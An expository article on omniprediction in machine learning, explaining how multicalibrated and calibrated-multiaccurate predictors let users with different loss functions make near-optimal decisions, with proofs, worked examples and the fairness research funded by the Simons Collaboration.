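# Omniprediction and Loss Minimization in the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness

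## The problem: one prediction, many decisions

Omniprediction is a guarantee about probability forecasts in machine learning. For each case, the predictor estimates the probability that some event will happen. People with different loss functions, which measure how bad each decision is given the outcome, can all use that same estimate to make decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a fixed class, without going back to the data. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021) and proved that, for a wide family of loss functions, it follows from multicalibration. Researchers had devised that condition to protect subgroups of a population from biased predictions.

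The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness helped fund this work. The Simons Foundation set it up in June 2020, under Omer Reingold of Stanford University, to build firm mathematical foundations for algorithmic fairness (Simons Foundation, *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*). Thirteen principal investigators shared $2 million a year from January 2021 (Simons Foundation, *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*). Multicalibration dates from 2018, before the collaboration existed. Of the 2021 paper's five authors, only Reingold lists the collaboration there, among several funders. All four authors acknowledge it in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022), as do three of the five in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*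 (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) and two of the six in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026). Parikshit Gopalan also spoke on omniprediction at the collaboration's February 2024 meeting (Simons Foundation, *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*).

### Training for one loss at a time

Fitting a model usually starts with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. An algorithm then searches for the model with the lowest average penalty on past data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, call this the standard method and point out that people often use it assuming, without saying so, that an accurate model will be good enough for whoever later acts on its predictions.

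That assumption fails easily. In the 2021 paper, Gopalan and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts whether a person has some medical condition. If the condition is an infectious disease, wrongly clearing someone to take a walk is a much smaller error than wrongly clearing them to work in a nursing home. If it is a heart condition, an unnecessary daily aspirin carries very different risks from an unnecessary cardiac catheterization. Future treatments will have risks and benefits that nobody could have included in the loss at training time. The same problem arises outside medicine. Gibbs and Tibshirani consider a government office that issues weather or epidemic forecasts to people with many different plans.

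Kanade (2026) writes in the lecture notes *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* that anyone who discovers a new loss after training has no option but to train again. The best prediction for one loss generally can't be worked out from the best prediction for another. Suppose that for some case the outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. Under squared error the best single prediction is the mean, 0.54 (Gopalan and colleagues, who give this example, mistakenly print 0.45). Under absolute error it is the median, about 0.83.

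### From probabilities to actions

Most of the theory deals with outcomes that take two values. Here x is a case, such as a patient's record, and y is its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Pairs (x, y) come from an unknown distribution, and E stands for an average over that distribution. A loss function l(y, t) measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to take action t when the outcome is y. A hypothesis c is a rule that assigns an action c(x) to every case, and a hypothesis class C is a set of such rules, such as all small decision trees. A predictor p gives each case a number p(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that y = 1.

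Someone who trusts the prediction knows what to do with it. If the event has probability p, action t costs p l(1, t) + (1 − p) l(0, t) on average, so the best action is

k_l(p) = the t that minimizes p l(1, t) + (1 − p) l(0, t).

This function k_l is the post-processing for the loss l. It turns the prediction p into an action without using the data or any other feature of the case. For the squared loss (y − t)², it returns p. For the absolute loss |y − t|, it returns 1 when p is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

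Take a yes-or-no decision. Acting when the event does not happen costs c0, failing to act when it does happen costs c1, and a correct choice costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p)c0 on average and holding back costs p c1, so acting is the better choice when

p ≥ c0/(c0 + c1).

Suppose a patient has a predicted probability of 0.2. If a needless treatment has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.1 and the doctor should treat, with an average loss of 0.8 rather than 1.8 for not treating. If both errors have a loss of 1, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the doctor should not treat, with an average loss of 0.2 rather than 0.8. Both decisions use the same prediction, and only the one-line calculation applied to it changes.

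### The true probabilities, and why nobody can learn them

All this works perfectly when the prediction is correct. Let p*(x) = E[y | x] be the true probability that y = 1 for case x. Statisticians call p* the Bayes optimal predictor. The outcome for x really does have probability p*(x), so no action has a lower expected loss than k_l(p*(x)), and in particular c(x) does not. Averaging over all cases gives

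E[l(y, k_l(p*(x)))] ≤ E[l(y, c(x))]

for every loss l and every rule c, whether or not c belongs to C. One function serves every user.

However, samples do not reveal p*. Suppose every patient in one population has a 20% chance of falling ill. In another, each patient's record determines whether they fall ill, and the 20% who do are scattered among the records with no pattern that anyone could detect. If no two patients have the same record, samples from the two populations look alike, however large they are. Yet p* is 0.2 for every patient in the first population and either 0 or 1 for each patient in the second.

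Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) makes a version of this point precise for data in which no single value of x has positive probability. If a confidence interval for p*(x) is valid for every distribution, its width has a lower bound that depends only on the distribution of the data, not on the sample size, according to the summary in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021). Assuming that p* is smooth helps, but the amount of data needed soon becomes impractical when x has many components.

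Practitioners usually fit a model anyway, say by logistic regression, and apply k_l to its output as if it were p*. Gopalan and colleagues object that this gives no strong guarantee when p* lies outside the family of models, which is the realistic case.

### What an omnipredictor guarantees

An omnipredictor keeps the recipe and lowers the bar. Let L be a family of loss functions and ε a small error. A predictor p is an (L, C, ε)-omnipredictor if, for every loss l in L,

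E[l(y, k_l(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[l(y, c(x))] + ε.

Casacuberta and colleagues use this form. The 2021 definition is slightly looser because it requires only that, for each loss, some function of p(x) meet the bound, not necessarily k_l. The difference is small in practice because the constructions in that paper use k_l with minor changes.

Training produces p once, before anyone names a loss. The benchmark is then the best c for whichever loss is named. The best rule for squared error and the best rule for nursing-home costs may have little in common, and p has to perform within ε of both.

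An omnipredictor is guaranteed to do well only in comparison with the rules in C, so how useful it is depends on the choice of C. Casacuberta and colleagues give an example where the guarantee means very little. Let x be a string of several fair coin flips, and let y record whether the number of heads is odd or even. The string determines y completely, so decisions based on p* would never be wrong. Suppose C contains only the rules that read a single coin. Then the predictor that always answers 1/2 is useless, but it is still an omnipredictor with zero error for all convex losses of bounded slope, because no single coin carries any information about y.

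### Why recalibrating one classifier is not enough

The simpler fix of training a classifier for one loss function, then adjusting its scores until they behave like probabilities, does not always work. Engineers have standard tools for this adjustment, such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but Gopalan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the approach fails.

A case is a pair x = (x1, x2), with both numbers between 0.1 and 1, and p*(x) = x1/(x1 + x2). The cost threshold from above tells the user to act when x1/(x1 + x2) ≥ c0/(c0 + c1), which rearranges to

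c1 x1 ≥ c0 x2.

So for any pair of costs, the best rule is linear, and its boundary is a line through the origin with slope c1/c0. This line is the diagonal when the costs are equal, and it is nine times as steep when c0 = 1 and c1 = 9.

Recalibrating the classifier for equal costs, whose score is x1 − x2, changes the probability attached to each score, but cases with the same score still get the same probability. The points (0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, 1.0) both score −0.3, while their true probabilities are 0.2 and about 0.41. If a needless action costs 1 and a missed case costs 2, the user should act when the probability is above 1/3, which means acting at (0.7, 1.0) but not at (0.1, 0.4). No function of the score can produce both decisions, because the classifier trained for equal costs gives the two points the same score.

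By contrast, an omnipredictor for the class containing only the coordinates x1 and x2 comes close to the lowest possible loss here for any fixed costs. Gopalan and colleagues note that such a predictor cannot itself belong to C.

### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

If p cannot match p*, it needs a weaker property that a learner can achieve. The useful candidates come from the study of fairness, and each restricts the errors y − p(x). In the definitions below, the functions c in C take values between −1 and 1. In the original fairness setting, each c marks a group of people, with c(x) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.

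**Calibration** means that among cases with prediction v, the outcome occurs a fraction v of the time, or E[y | p(x) = v] = v. The expected calibration error measures how far a predictor falls short:

ECE(p) = E| E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |.

This is a modest demand, since a forecaster who quotes the population average to everyone meets it.

**Multiaccuracy** with error δ means that for every c in C,

| E[c(x)(y − p(x))] | ≤ δ.

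Calibration sorts cases by the prediction they received, whereas multiaccuracy sorts them by the functions in C, regardless of the prediction. For a group that makes up a fraction q of the population, multiaccuracy limits the average error within the group to δ/q, a bound that is useful for large groups but too loose to constrain the error for tiny ones.

A predictor can be exactly multiaccurate and still be no better than a coin flip. In an example of Kanade's, x consists of three random bits, y is their majority, and C contains all rules that use only the first two bits. Let p be the majority after flipping the third bit. Its errors are uncorrelated with everything in C, so it is exactly multiaccurate, yet it is wrong half the time. A simple rule in C, "predict 1 only if the first two bits are both 1", is wrong only a quarter of the time. Checking calibration would reveal the problem with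 p, because y = 1 in only half the cases where p predicts 1 with certainty.

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires both conditions together. **Multicalibration** is stronger again. It applies the multiaccuracy test separately among cases that share a prediction, so that for every c in C,

E| E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x)] | ≤ δ.

An invented example shows how multicalibration differs from calibrated multiaccuracy. A predictor assigns only the values 0.3 and 0.7, each to half of a population that is split evenly between members of a group and non-members.

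| | Event rate when p(x) = 0.3 | Event rate when p(x) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Non-members | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The bottom row shows that the predictor is calibrated overall. Within the group, the overestimate at 0.3 cancels the underestimate at 0.7, so the predictor is also multiaccurate for the group. But multicalibration rules out this predictor, because group members with a prediction of 0.3 have a true risk of 0.2 and those with a prediction of 0.7 have a true risk of 0.8.

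The remaining definition concerns an algorithm, not a property of p. A **weak agnostic learner** for C receives cases with labels z equal to −1 or 1. With high probability it meets the following condition, for fixed numbers α ≥ β > 0:

if some c in C has E[c(x)z] ≥ α, it returns a rule h with E[h(x)z] ≥ β.

The rule h can be only slightly better than guessing. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which some rule in the class labels about 70% of cases correctly, but the learner only has to find one that labels 51% correctly. These accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.02 in the formula.

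Such a learner can also search for unfairness. If each case is given a random label z whose average is y − p(x), then E[c(x)z] equals E[c(x)(y − p(x))], the quantity that multiaccuracy bounds. So if any c reveals a large enough violation, the learner can detect it. Running the same search among cases with equal predictions tests for multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues build their multicalibrated predictors by repeating this search and correcting p each time it finds a violation.

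## Why a multicalibrated predictor serves every convex loss

Multicalibration only limits how far the errors of p can correlate with the functions in C, and its definition involves no losses, actions or costs. Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless proved that this limit is enough for omniprediction, as long as the losses are convex and not too steep.

### The theorem

The theorem starts from a partition, which divides the cases into parts S_1, ..., S_m so that every case belongs to exactly one part. The predictor gives every case in a part the same number, the average outcome there:

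p(x) = p_i = E[y | x in S_i] for every x in S_i.

Such a predictor is automatically calibrated. It may still miss something, because a function c in C may carry information about y within a part. The covariance measures how much:

Cov_i(c, y) = E_i[c(x)y] − E_i[c(x)] E_i[y],

where E_i is the average over the cases in S_i. The partition is α-approximately multicalibrated for C if, for every c in C, the absolute value of this covariance is at most α on average, with each part weighted by its share of the population. This is the earlier multicalibration condition in another form, since E_i[c(x)(y − p_i)] equals the covariance. The functions in C may now take any real values.

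A loss is convex if, for each outcome y, the graph of l(y, t) against t never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so the loss of an average of actions is at most the average of their losses. A loss is Lipschitz with constant B if changing the action by some amount changes the loss by at most B times that amount. The losses for y = 0 and y = 1 can be different functions of t, so a miss may incur a much larger loss than a false alarm.

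Theorem 6.3 of the 2021 paper is this: if the partition is α-approximately multicalibrated for C, then p is an omnipredictor for C and all these losses, with error at most

2αB + ε.

Here ε only allows for losses that are too steep somewhere, whereas in the earlier definition it was the whole error. The slope of the loss has to stay below B only on some interval I of actions, as long as I contains, for each outcome, an action whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. The post-processing k_l then chooses the best action in I.

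Many standard losses qualify:

| Loss | Formula | Interval I | B | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted absolute error | c0·t if y = 0, c1(1 − t) if y = 1 | 0 to 1 | larger of c0 and c1 | 0 |
| Squared error | (y − t)² | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^((1−2y)t)) | all real numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + (1−2y)t) | all real numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^((1−2y)t) | −ln(1/ε) to ln(1/ε) | 1/ε | any positive number |

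Only the exponential loss requires ε above zero, and its guarantee is much weaker. Its total error is 2α/ε + ε, which reaches its minimum of 2√(2α) at ε = √(2α). For α = 0.005, this minimum is 0.2, compared with an error of 0.01 for the logistic loss.

The first row includes yes-or-no decisions. If every rule in C outputs 0 or 1, cost-weighted absolute error counts false alarms and misses, each with its own weight, and k_l also returns 0 or 1.

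### The proof

A rule c in C may prescribe many different actions within a single part S_i. For a fixed loss l, the proof replaces them all with one constant action and bounds how much this can increase the loss.

Convexity comes in first. Let a_1 be the average of c(x) over the cases in the part with y = 1, and a_0 the average over those with y = 0. Since averaging the actions for a given outcome cannot raise the loss,

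E_i[l(y, c(x))] ≥ p_i l(1, a_1) + (1 − p_i) l(0, a_0).

Nobody could follow the strategy on the right, because choosing between a_1 and a_0 requires knowing the outcome. Its loss is only a lower bound on the loss of c.

Next come the small covariance and the Lipschitz condition. Let a be the average of c(x) over the whole part. Because y is either 0 or 1, a line of algebra gives

Cov_i(c, y) = p_i(a_1 − a) = (1 − p_i)(a − a_0).

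If the covariance is small, a_1 and a_0 are both close to a, unless one outcome is rare, in which case the gap for that outcome has little effect on the average loss. Replacing a_1 by a changes the loss by at most B|a_1 − a| on a fraction p_i of the cases, so it changes the average loss in this part by at most B|Cov_i(c, y)|. The same bound holds for a_0. Together, the two replacements change the average loss by at most 2B|Cov_i(c, y)| in this part, and by at most 2αB over all parts.

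What remains is the constant action a, in a part where y = 1 with frequency exactly p_i. By definition, k_l(p_i) is the best constant action for that frequency. Hence

E[l(y, k_l(p(x)))] ≤ E[l(y, c(x))] + 2αB.

If a_1, a_0 or a lies outside I, moving it to the nearest endpoint of I adds the remaining ε to the error. Kanade gives the same proof for B = 1 and ε = 0, where the error is 2α.

The loss l appears only in the analysis. Neither the partition nor α depends on it, so the same bound on the covariances works for every convex loss.

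### A worked example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, and y = 1 for 80% of A and 20% of B. Let C contain just one rule, "act on A", which equals 1 on A and 0 on B.

Predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. But the covariance between membership of A and the outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the predictor is not multicalibrated. Splitting the population into A and B gives predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. Membership of A is constant within each part, so the covariance within each part is zero.

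The table shows the average loss when both errors cost 1, and when a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9.

| | Costs 1 and 1 | Costs 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 0.5 for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictions 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rule "act on A" | 0.2 | 1.0 |

At equal costs, the single prediction of 0.5 is 0.3 worse than the rule. That is exactly 2αB for α = 0.15 and B = 1, so the factor of 2 in the theorem cannot be lowered. In the proof's notation, a_1 = 0.8, a_0 = 0.2 and a = 0.5. Averaging the actions for each outcome leaves the loss unchanged because absolute error is linear between 0 and 1, so the whole gap comes from replacing both 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5.

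When a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is 0.1. Both 0.8 and 0.2 exceed it, so the best policy is to act on everyone, which produces false alarms for half the population and no misses, for a total loss of 0.5. The rule "act on A" produces false alarms for 10% of the population and misses for another 10%, for a total loss of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. The theorem guarantees only that the omnipredictor matches the rule, but here its loss is half the rule's. The crude prediction of 0.5 also leads to acting on everyone, so testing it with this loss function alone would not reveal its defect.

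### Learning the partition

The learning algorithm uses the weak agnostic learner for C, with covariance replacing correlation. The threshold α becomes α/2 and β becomes w, and the learner returns a yes-or-no rule h that need not belong to C.

Gopalan and colleagues state the algorithm for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into m bands of width δ = αw²/12.

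1. Start with a single part that contains every case.
2. Run the weak learner on each part that holds at least a fraction α/(4m) of the population. Run it once with the labels y and once with 1 − y, to catch both positive and negative covariances.
3. If the learner returns a rule h with covariance of at least w, split that part into the cases with h(x) = 1 and those with h(x) = 0.
4. Whenever there are more than 2m parts, merge all the parts whose average outcomes fall in the same band. At most m parts remain.
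5. Stop when the learner finds nothing in any part large enough to search, and predict the average outcome in each part.

When the algorithm stops, no c in C has a covariance above α/2 in any large part, since otherwise the learner would have found a rule there. There are at most 2m small parts, each with less than α/(4m) of the population, so together they hold less than α/2 of it. If the functions in C take values between 0 and 1, the small parts add less than α/2 to the average covariance. The total is at most α, as the theorem requires.

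It is less obvious that the algorithm stops at all, because merging undoes some of the splitting. The proof tracks the average of p(x)². Since p predicts the average outcome in each part,

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[y] − E[p(x)²],

so the tracked quantity rises exactly when the squared error falls. In the example of groups A and B, the split raises it from 0.25 to 0.34 and lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. In general each split raises it by at least αw²/(4m). A merge lowers it by at most 2δ, because only parts with nearly equal averages merge. At least m splits must take place before each merge, and these add at least αw²/4, which is 3δ. Every cycle of splits and a merge therefore gains at least δ. The average of p(x)² can never exceed 1, so there are at most 1/δ cycles.

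The finished predictor is a branching program, a kind of flow chart in which each case passes through a series of yes-or-no questions and paths that separated earlier can rejoin where parts merged. For two outcomes, Gopalan and colleagues bound the number of parts by 48/(αw²). This bound is pessimistic. With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, it allows 192,000 parts, while the two-group example needs only two.

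Much of this procedure is older than omniprediction. In 2002, Mansour and McAllester published a similar algorithm for boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong classifier. Gopalan and colleagues observed that such algorithms end with a multicalibrated partition, so their output is good for many losses besides classification error. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives algorithms that learn multicalibrated predictors and omnipredictors from close to the smallest possible number of samples.

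The demanding assumption is that the class has an efficient weak learner. Absolute error is one of the convex losses, so an omnipredictor for a class of yes-or-no rules also classifies cases nearly as accurately as the best rule in the class. If no efficient algorithm can do this for some class, then none can achieve omniprediction for it, and the class has no efficient weak learner. Linear classifiers are probably such a class. Kanade explains that finding a linear classifier with nearly the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so researchers expect no fast algorithm to solve it in general. Researchers also conjecture that the task remains hard even if the learner may output another kind of function.

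### Weighted sums, subgroups and other outcomes

A multicalibrated predictor for C also competes with many rules outside C. Take a weighted sum of functions in C,

g(x) = w_0 + w_1 c_1(x) + w_2 c_2(x) + ...,

where the absolute values of the weights, leaving out the constant w_0, add up to at most W. Covariance is linear and a constant has no covariance with anything, so the average covariance of g with the outcome is at most αW. Corollary 6.5 follows immediately: p is an omnipredictor for all these sums, with error 2αBW + ε. To keep the first term at 0.02 with B = 1 and W = 10, for example, the partition needs α = 0.001.

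Popular learning methods produce such sums. AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, looks for the weighted sum with the least exponential loss, and logistic regression looks for the one with the least logistic loss. A single multicalibrated partition competes with both. It also competes with any yes-or-no rule that these sums approximate well, since replacing a rule with a sum that differs from it by η on average changes the absolute error by at most η.

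A multicalibrated predictor sometimes does much better than every weighted sum of functions in C. In one of the paper's examples, x consists of two fair random bits and C contains just the two bits. With one parameter set to 0.02, the probability that y = 1 is 1 for x = (0, 1), 0 for (0, 0), and 0.02 for the other two values. The best classifier among the weighted sums copies the second bit and is wrong 25% of the time. Any sufficiently well multicalibrated partition must put (0, 1) in a part of its own, because in any larger part one of the bits would be correlated with the outcome. The classifier built from such a partition is wrong only 1% of the time.

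Corollary 6.6 extends the guarantee to subgroups. A predictor with a low average loss may still serve a small group badly. To prevent this, let 𝒯 be a family of groups and P a class of rules that includes the constant 1, and multicalibrate for all products T(x)c(x), where T is the membership function of a group in 𝒯 and c is a rule in P. Then p is an omnipredictor for P within every group T, with error 2α′B + ε, where

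α′ = α(1 + M)/Pr(T)

and M is the largest absolute value that any rule in P takes. For a group that makes up 5% of the population and rules between 0 and 1, α′ is 40α. The guarantee thus weakens as groups get smaller, but it allows each group its own loss and its own best rule. Gopalan and colleagues mention age groups that react differently to the same treatment. If simple decision trees define the groups, the requirement is modest: multicalibrating for trees of depth d1 + d2 gives a predictor that competes with trees of depth d2 inside any group that a tree of depth d1 picks out.

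The theorem also holds for more than two outcomes. The predictor then gives a probability for each outcome, and with r outcomes the error becomes rαB + ε. For a numerical outcome between 0 and 1, the learner can round y to a grid and predict a distribution, from which a user can compute the mean for squared error or the median for absolute error. But the bound on the number of parts grows exponentially with r.

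### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem requires convex losses and compares p with weighted sums of functions in C. A small example by Gopalan and colleagues shows that neither restriction can simply be dropped.

In the earlier coin-flip example, there are three fair random bits, and y = 1 when the number of ones is even. Suppose C now contains all affine functions of the bits (weighted sums plus a constant). No single bit has any covariance with y, so no affine function does either. The partition with a single part, which predicts 1/2 for everyone, is therefore perfectly multicalibrated. Any post-processing of this prediction gives the same action in every case, so the absolute error is at least 1/2.

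Compare this with the majority rule, which answers 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.5.

| Number of ones | Share of cases | y | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 (right) |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 (right) |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The majority rule is wrong only a quarter of the time. It is a threshold of a function in C, meaning a rule that answers 1 when that function reaches some value. So multicalibration for C does not give omniprediction for thresholds of C, even under a convex loss. The proof does not carry over to thresholds because the majority rule has covariance 1/8 with y, which multicalibration for C does not limit. With α = 1/8 and B = 1, the bound 2αB would be 1/4, which equals the gap between the two errors.

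The same example shows that the result does not extend to non-convex losses. Take the loss |y − 1(t ≥ 0)|, which treats every action t of zero or more as "yes" and every negative action as "no". The function g(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 belongs to C and has a loss of 1/4, because its sign reproduces the majority rule. The constant prediction still has a loss of at least 1/2. Here the averaging step in the proof fails. The average of g is 0 both when y = 1 and when y = 0, so averaging turns a useful rule into the constant answer "yes" and doubles its loss. Smoothing the jump at zero into a steep S-shaped curve narrows the gap somewhat but does not close it.

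There is also a computational reason to expect such a gap. A weak learner for affine functions of a few bits is easy to build, because it only has to check the covariance of each bit with the outcome. Thresholds of affine functions are linear classifiers, and researchers believe that competing with the best linear classifier is a hard learning problem. If multicalibration for the affine functions were enough to compete with their thresholds, it would give a fast way to solve that problem. Multicalibrating for the thresholds extends the guarantee to them and to many non-convex losses, as Casacuberta and colleagues note, but it requires a weak learner for that harder class.

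## Which fairness conditions omniprediction needs

Multicalibration is sufficient for omniprediction when the losses are convex. Whether it is also necessary, or a weaker condition would suffice, depends on the losses in L and on how strong a version of omniprediction one wants.

### Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones

In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and colleagues reach omniprediction differently, starting from a thought experiment. They replace the real outcome of each case x with a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. In this simulated world p is the Bayes optimal predictor, so for every loss l, no rule c has lower expected loss than taking the action k_l(p(x)).

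This helps only if the real world resembles the simulated one. Complete resemblance would require p = p*, which is out of reach, but omniprediction depends on just one kind of quantity: how much more c loses than the post-processed prediction. For each loss l and rule c, define the test

u(x, y) = l(y, c(x)) − l(y, k_l(p(x))).

The predictor satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI, with error ε if for every l in L and c in C

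| E[u(x, y)] − E[u(x, ỹ)] | ≤ ε.

Omniprediction follows without any convexity assumption. The average of u over simulated outcomes is at least 0 because p is optimal there. The average of u over real outcomes is therefore at least −ε, so the post-processed prediction loses at most ε more than c.

Loss OI is stronger than this proof requires. Omniprediction follows if p does not do much worse against c in reality than in the simulation, but loss OI also rules out p doing much better.

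### Splitting loss OI into calibration and multiaccuracy

The test u is a difference of two losses, so it is enough for each of them to have nearly the same average in both worlds. Gopalan and colleagues give the two requirements names:

- **Decision OI** requires this of the loss from acting on p, l(y, k_l(p(x))).
- **Hypothesis OI** requires it of the loss from following c, l(y, c(x)), for every c in C.

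If decision OI holds with error ε1 and hypothesis OI with error ε2, loss OI holds with error ε1 + ε2.

Both turn out to be familiar. Let

∂l(t) = l(1, t) − l(0, t),

the extra loss from action t when the event happens. Since y is 0 or 1, l(y, t) = l(0, t) + y ∂l(t). Replacing simulated outcomes with real ones therefore changes the average loss of c by exactly

E[∂l(c(x)) (y − p(x))].

This is the quantity that multiaccuracy bounds, with ∂l(c(x)) in place of c(x). Hypothesis OI is thus the same condition as multiaccuracy for the functions ∂l(c(x)). For decision OI the same calculation gives

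E[∂l(k_l(p(x))) (y − p(x))].

The factor multiplying the error now depends on x only through p(x), so this is a form of calibration with weights that depend on the prediction. If ∂l is between −1 and 1, the expression is at most the expected calibration error, so ordinary calibration is sufficient for decision OI.

For squared error, ∂l(t) = (1 − t)² − t² = 1 − 2t, so decision OI weights each error by 1 − 2p(x), which is zero when p(x) = 1/2.

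Decision OI involves only p(x) and hypothesis OI only c(x), so the pair is easier to achieve than multicalibration whenever the functions ∂l(c(x)) are simple.

### When calibrated multiaccuracy is sufficient

They are simplest for losses of the form

l(y, t) = g(t) − yt,

where g is convex and its slope takes every value between 0 and 1. These losses come from generalized linear models, the family of statistical methods that includes linear and logistic regression. Taking g(t) = t²/2 gives half the squared error, apart from a term that no action can change, and g(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives the logistic loss. In every case ∂l(t) = −t, so hypothesis OI is just multiaccuracy for C itself.

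Calibrated multiaccuracy for C therefore guarantees loss OI, and so omniprediction, for all these losses. The guarantee also covers weighted sums of rules in C. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most B, the error is α1 + Bα2, where α1 is the weighted calibration error and α2 is the multiaccuracy error. For the logistic loss, the best action, log(p/(1 − p)), grows without limit in absolute value as p approaches 0 or 1, so Gopalan and colleagues cap it, which adds a small error.

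The earlier predictor with values 0.3 and 0.7 satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, so it is an omnipredictor for these losses against every rule that outputs a constant and adds a second constant for members, even though it is not multicalibrated.

For squared error, exact loss OI has a geometric meaning. It holds when, for every c,

E[(p*(x) − c(x))²] = E[(p*(x) − p(x))²] + E[(p(x) − c(x))²].

This is Pythagoras's theorem for the triangle formed by the truth p*, the predictor p and a rule c, with the right angle at p. The first term on the right does not depend on c, so the rule closest to p is also the rule closest to p*, even though nobody can observe p*.

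Binary classifiers are another easy case. If c(x) is always 0 or 1, any function of c(x) is a constant plus a multiple of c(x), so a multiaccurate predictor has small error for that function too. When the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both at most α, loss OI holds with error 4α for every loss with ∂l between −1 and 1, convex or not. Competing only with binary classifiers under these losses therefore does not require multicalibration.

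Standard software for logistic regression can meet the multiaccuracy part of the condition, using a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights. At the optimum, the slope of the average loss in the weight on c is E[c(x)(p(x) − y)], and its absolute value is at most α because the penalty cannot offset a steeper slope. The fitted model is therefore multiaccurate with error α. Recalibrating it may undo the multiaccuracy, so Gopalan and colleagues alternate between enforcing multiaccuracy and recalibrating, and each step lowers the squared error.

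A version with linear regression and isotonic regression was tested on synthetic two-dimensional data. The table gives average losses, and its first row is for a linear model fitted separately for each loss.

| | Squared | Absolute | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to each loss | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.635 |
| Linear regression alone | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.22 |

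Linear regression does well on the loss it minimizes and badly on the others. The calibrated multiaccurate predictor performs close to or better than the specialized models. Gopalan and colleagues present this small experiment on artificial data as a proof of concept.

### Losses that need a richer audit

For other losses, ∂l(c(x)) can be a complicated function of c(x), and multiaccuracy for C may not cover it. Calibration together with multiaccuracy for every function of c(x) with values between −1 and 1 is enough to give loss OI for all losses with ∂l in that range. If the losses are also Lipschitz, the multiaccuracy condition only needs to hold for the indicators of c(x) lying in short intervals.

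The remedy works on the earlier parity example. There, p is 1/2 everywhere, and multicalibration for affine functions was not enough for a loss that treats every t ≥ 0 as "yes". For this loss, ∂l(t) is −1 when t ≥ 0 and 1 otherwise. Applying ∂l to x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 gives 1 − 2m(x), where m is the majority rule. The richer audit therefore includes m, and p fails it because m has covariance 1/8 with y.

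Multicalibration for C is not enough for loss OI even when every loss is convex. Gopalan and colleagues show this on the same data with the fourth-power loss (y − t)⁴. With the bits and the outcome y recoded as 1 or −1, y is the product x1x2x3. If c is the average of the three bits, expanding the fourth power shows that the real and simulated losses of c differ by a multiple of E[y c(x)³]. The expectation is not zero, because the expansion of c³ includes a multiple of x1x2x3, which equals y.

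The constant prediction is still an omnipredictor here, as the 2021 theorem guarantees. The rule c does worse than the constant action in both worlds, but by a smaller margin in the real one. Checking the powers of c(x) up to the cube, along with calibration, would be enough for loss OI with this loss.

### Swap omniprediction, where multicalibration is necessary

All these results concern sufficiency. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, found a guarantee for which multicalibration is necessary too. They describe it as a game:

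1. The predictor chooses p.
2. An adversary sees p and, for each value v that p takes, picks a loss l_v from L and a rule c_v from C.
3. Among the cases with p(x) = v, the predictor takes the action k_l(v) for the loss l_v, and the adversary follows c_v.

The predictor p is a swap omnipredictor with error ε if, whatever the adversary picks, p's average loss over all cases exceeds the adversary's by at most ε. In ordinary omniprediction, the adversary must use one loss and one rule for all cases. The name comes from swap regret in the theory of repeated decisions, because a forecaster with this guarantee gains little by swapping any prediction for a rule in C.

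Two related notions complete the picture. Swap agnostic learning is the same game with a single fixed loss. Swap multicalibration lets the auditor choose a different c for each predicted value:

E[ max over c in C of | E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x)] | ] ≤ α.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that three properties of a predictor are equivalent, apart from at most a quadratic change in the errors:

- It is swap multicalibrated for C.
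- It is a swap omnipredictor for suitably bounded convex losses, against weighted sums of functions in C.
- It is a swap agnostic learner for squared error alone, against such sums with total weight at most 2.

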